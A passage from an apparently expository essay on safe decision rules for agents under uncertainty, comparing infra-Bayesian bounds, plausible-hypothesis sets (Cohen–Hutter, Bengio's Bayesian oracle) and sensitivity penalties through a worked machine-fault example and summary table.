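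up to logarithmic factors, where the best previous bound grew as T^(2/3). With H = 10, S = 10 and A = 2, this is about 447 · √T. Each episode's reward is at most about 1, so even without the omitted factors the bound promises nothing until after about 200,000 episodes. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is also not computationally efficient.

*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies only prediction. The learner may predict several labels at once, and its prediction counts as correct if one of them is the correct label and the true hypothesis allows all of them. For any class of hypotheses, the lowest achievable number of mistakes in N rounds is either bounded by a constant, proportional to √N, or proportional to N, up to logarithmic factors. Classes in the last group are unlearnable even though the learner can predict several labels.

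None of this protects an agent from irreversible losses. In the episodic setting, each episode starts afresh, so damage in one doesn't carry over to the next. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* notes that neither theory explains well what to do when an action may be a trap, and calls infra-Bayesianism's current guarantees for general environments "pretty weak". The guarantees also require the class to contain a true model. A model that allows anything is always true, but it guarantees only the worst possible reward.

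Aryal and colleagues built a small infra-Bayesian agent for problems where earlier actions don't affect later ones, and its worst-case regret was lower than that of classical agents in a test with unquantifiable uncertainty. The agent can combine hypotheses with weights, as a Bayesian does, or without them, by taking the worst case. Suppose two engineers put the chance of a fault in a machine at 0.002 and 0.02. A Bayesian who weights them equally gets 0.011 and leaves the machine off, while one who gives the more optimistic engineer a weight of 0.6 gets 0.0092 and starts it. An agent that takes the worst case uses 0.02 and leaves the machine off. Its choice doesn't depend on weights, but it is very sensitive to which engineers are included, because it would start the machine if the pessimistic one were removed.

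### Consulting only plausible hypotheses

In 2020, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter proposed an agent that builds its set from the hypotheses with the highest posterior weight. It adds hypotheses in order of weight until their total reaches β, then chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. It can also defer to a mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that if the truth is among its hypotheses and β is high enough, the agent probably never causes an event of a kind that has not happened before. Unlike the infra-Bayesian bounds, this guarantee covers traps.

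Yoshua Bengio and colleagues use a similar set to judge another agent's actions in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Their set includes every hypothesis with a posterior weight of at least α, and a Bayesian forecaster estimates the risk of an action as the highest probability of harm under any hypothesis in the set. If the set contains the true hypothesis, this estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm.

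Both guarantees depend on the prior weight of the truth, P. If the truth is on the list, one divided by its posterior weight is a martingale that starts at 1/P. A non-negative martingale has a chance of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value, so with probability at least 1 − δ the truth's posterior weight never falls below δP. The forecaster therefore keeps the truth in its set if

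α < δ · P

Cohen and Hutter's agent keeps any hypothesis whose weight exceeds 1 − β, so by the same reasoning, 1 − β must be less than δ · P.

If the warier agent wants δ = 0.05, the weight of a real fault should stay above 0.05 · 0.011 = 0.00055. With α = 0.0005, it stops considering the fault after five passed tests, and a faulty machine has a 1/32 chance, about 3 per cent, of passing all five. But an agent that gave the fault a prior weight of 0.0001 would never consider it, and would start a faulty machine at once.

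Nobody knows P in practice. Setting α very low protects against a small P, but then the set contains so many hypotheses that almost any action looks harmful under one of them. For a true hypothesis with a weight of 2^(−100), δ = 0.05 requires α to be below 4 · 10^(−32). *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* also gives a bound without a cutoff. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm is at most

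max over i of [posterior weight of i · harm under i] / (δ · P)

Suppose the largest of these products is one in a million. With δ = 0.05 and P = 0.001, the bound is 0.02. If P is a hundred times smaller, the bound is 2, which limits nothing.

A sharp cutoff also makes an action's value discontinuous in the prior, unlike ordinary expected utility. Suppose a fault can appear only at full power, so that no test can reveal it, and the cutoff α is 0.01. The bolder agent gives the fault a weight of 0.009, so it ignores the fault and gives starting a worst-case value of +1. The warier agent gives the fault a weight of 0.011, so it considers the fault and gets −99. The difference of 0.002 in the prior changes the worst-case value by 100, the whole range of payoffs, but changes expected utility by only 0.2.

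### Penalizing sensitivity

Two proposals from 2026 keep a single posterior and charge each action for its sensitivity. Gotoh and colleagues show that, for small errors, optimizing for the worst case amounts to minimizing expected cost plus two penalties. If errors are measured by KL divergence, with a limit ε for the posterior and δ for the likelihood, the score is approximately

expected cost + √(2ε) · S(post) + √(2δ) · S(lik)

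Here S(post) is the standard deviation of the expected cost across hypotheses, and S(lik) is the average standard deviation of the cost within each hypothesis.

For the machine, S(lik) is zero because each hypothesis fixes the payoff. S(post) for starting is

100 · √[p(1 − p)]

which is 7.05 at p = 0.005. With ε = 0.01, the penalty is 1.00, more than the expected gain of 0.5, so the owner leaves the machine off. One passed test lowers the penalty to 0.71 and raises the expected gain to 0.75, so the owner starts it. The penalty shrinks as the evidence accumulates, which a fixed margin of error in the posterior would not do under unrestricted contamination.

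The penalized value is continuous in p but can change steeply near p = 0. Raising p from 0 to 0.0001 lowers expected utility by 0.01 and raises the penalty by 0.14. An agent that has dropped the fault from its hypotheses subtracts neither amount, since the standard deviation covers only hypotheses with positive weight.

Van Oosten and Wang (2026), in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, point out that choosing a credal set does not settle how it should change with new information. They build the set from the posterior and a separate parameter for the agent's caution. In a simple version, the agent may multiply any hypothesis's weight by up to k. With k = 3, the worst-case probability of a fault is 0.015 before testing and 0.0075 after one pass. They prove that such sets shrink as the posterior concentrates, and that the worst-case value approaches the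 ordinary one. If no test can reveal a fault, the posterior never concentrates, so the agent stays cautious about it.

The table compares the rules for a machine with p = 0.005.

| Rule | Starts the machine if | What is continuous in the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | p is below 0.01 | Expected utility |
| Worst case under contamination | ε is below 0.0050 | Worst-case value |
| Worst case within a KL divergence C | C is below 0.0019 | Worst-case value |
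| Penalty on posterior sensitivity | ε is below 0.0025 | Penalized value |
| Weights multiplied by up to k | k is below 2 | Worst-case value |
| Worst case over hypotheses with weight α or more | α is above 0.005 | Neither value nor action |

The third and fourth rows differ because the standard deviation only approximates the worst case, and does so poorly for a rare, large loss. When the only options are to start the machine or leave it off, a small change in the prior can still switch the action under any of these rules. Avoiding this requires choosing at random, as in Thompson sampling, or having a range of options in between.
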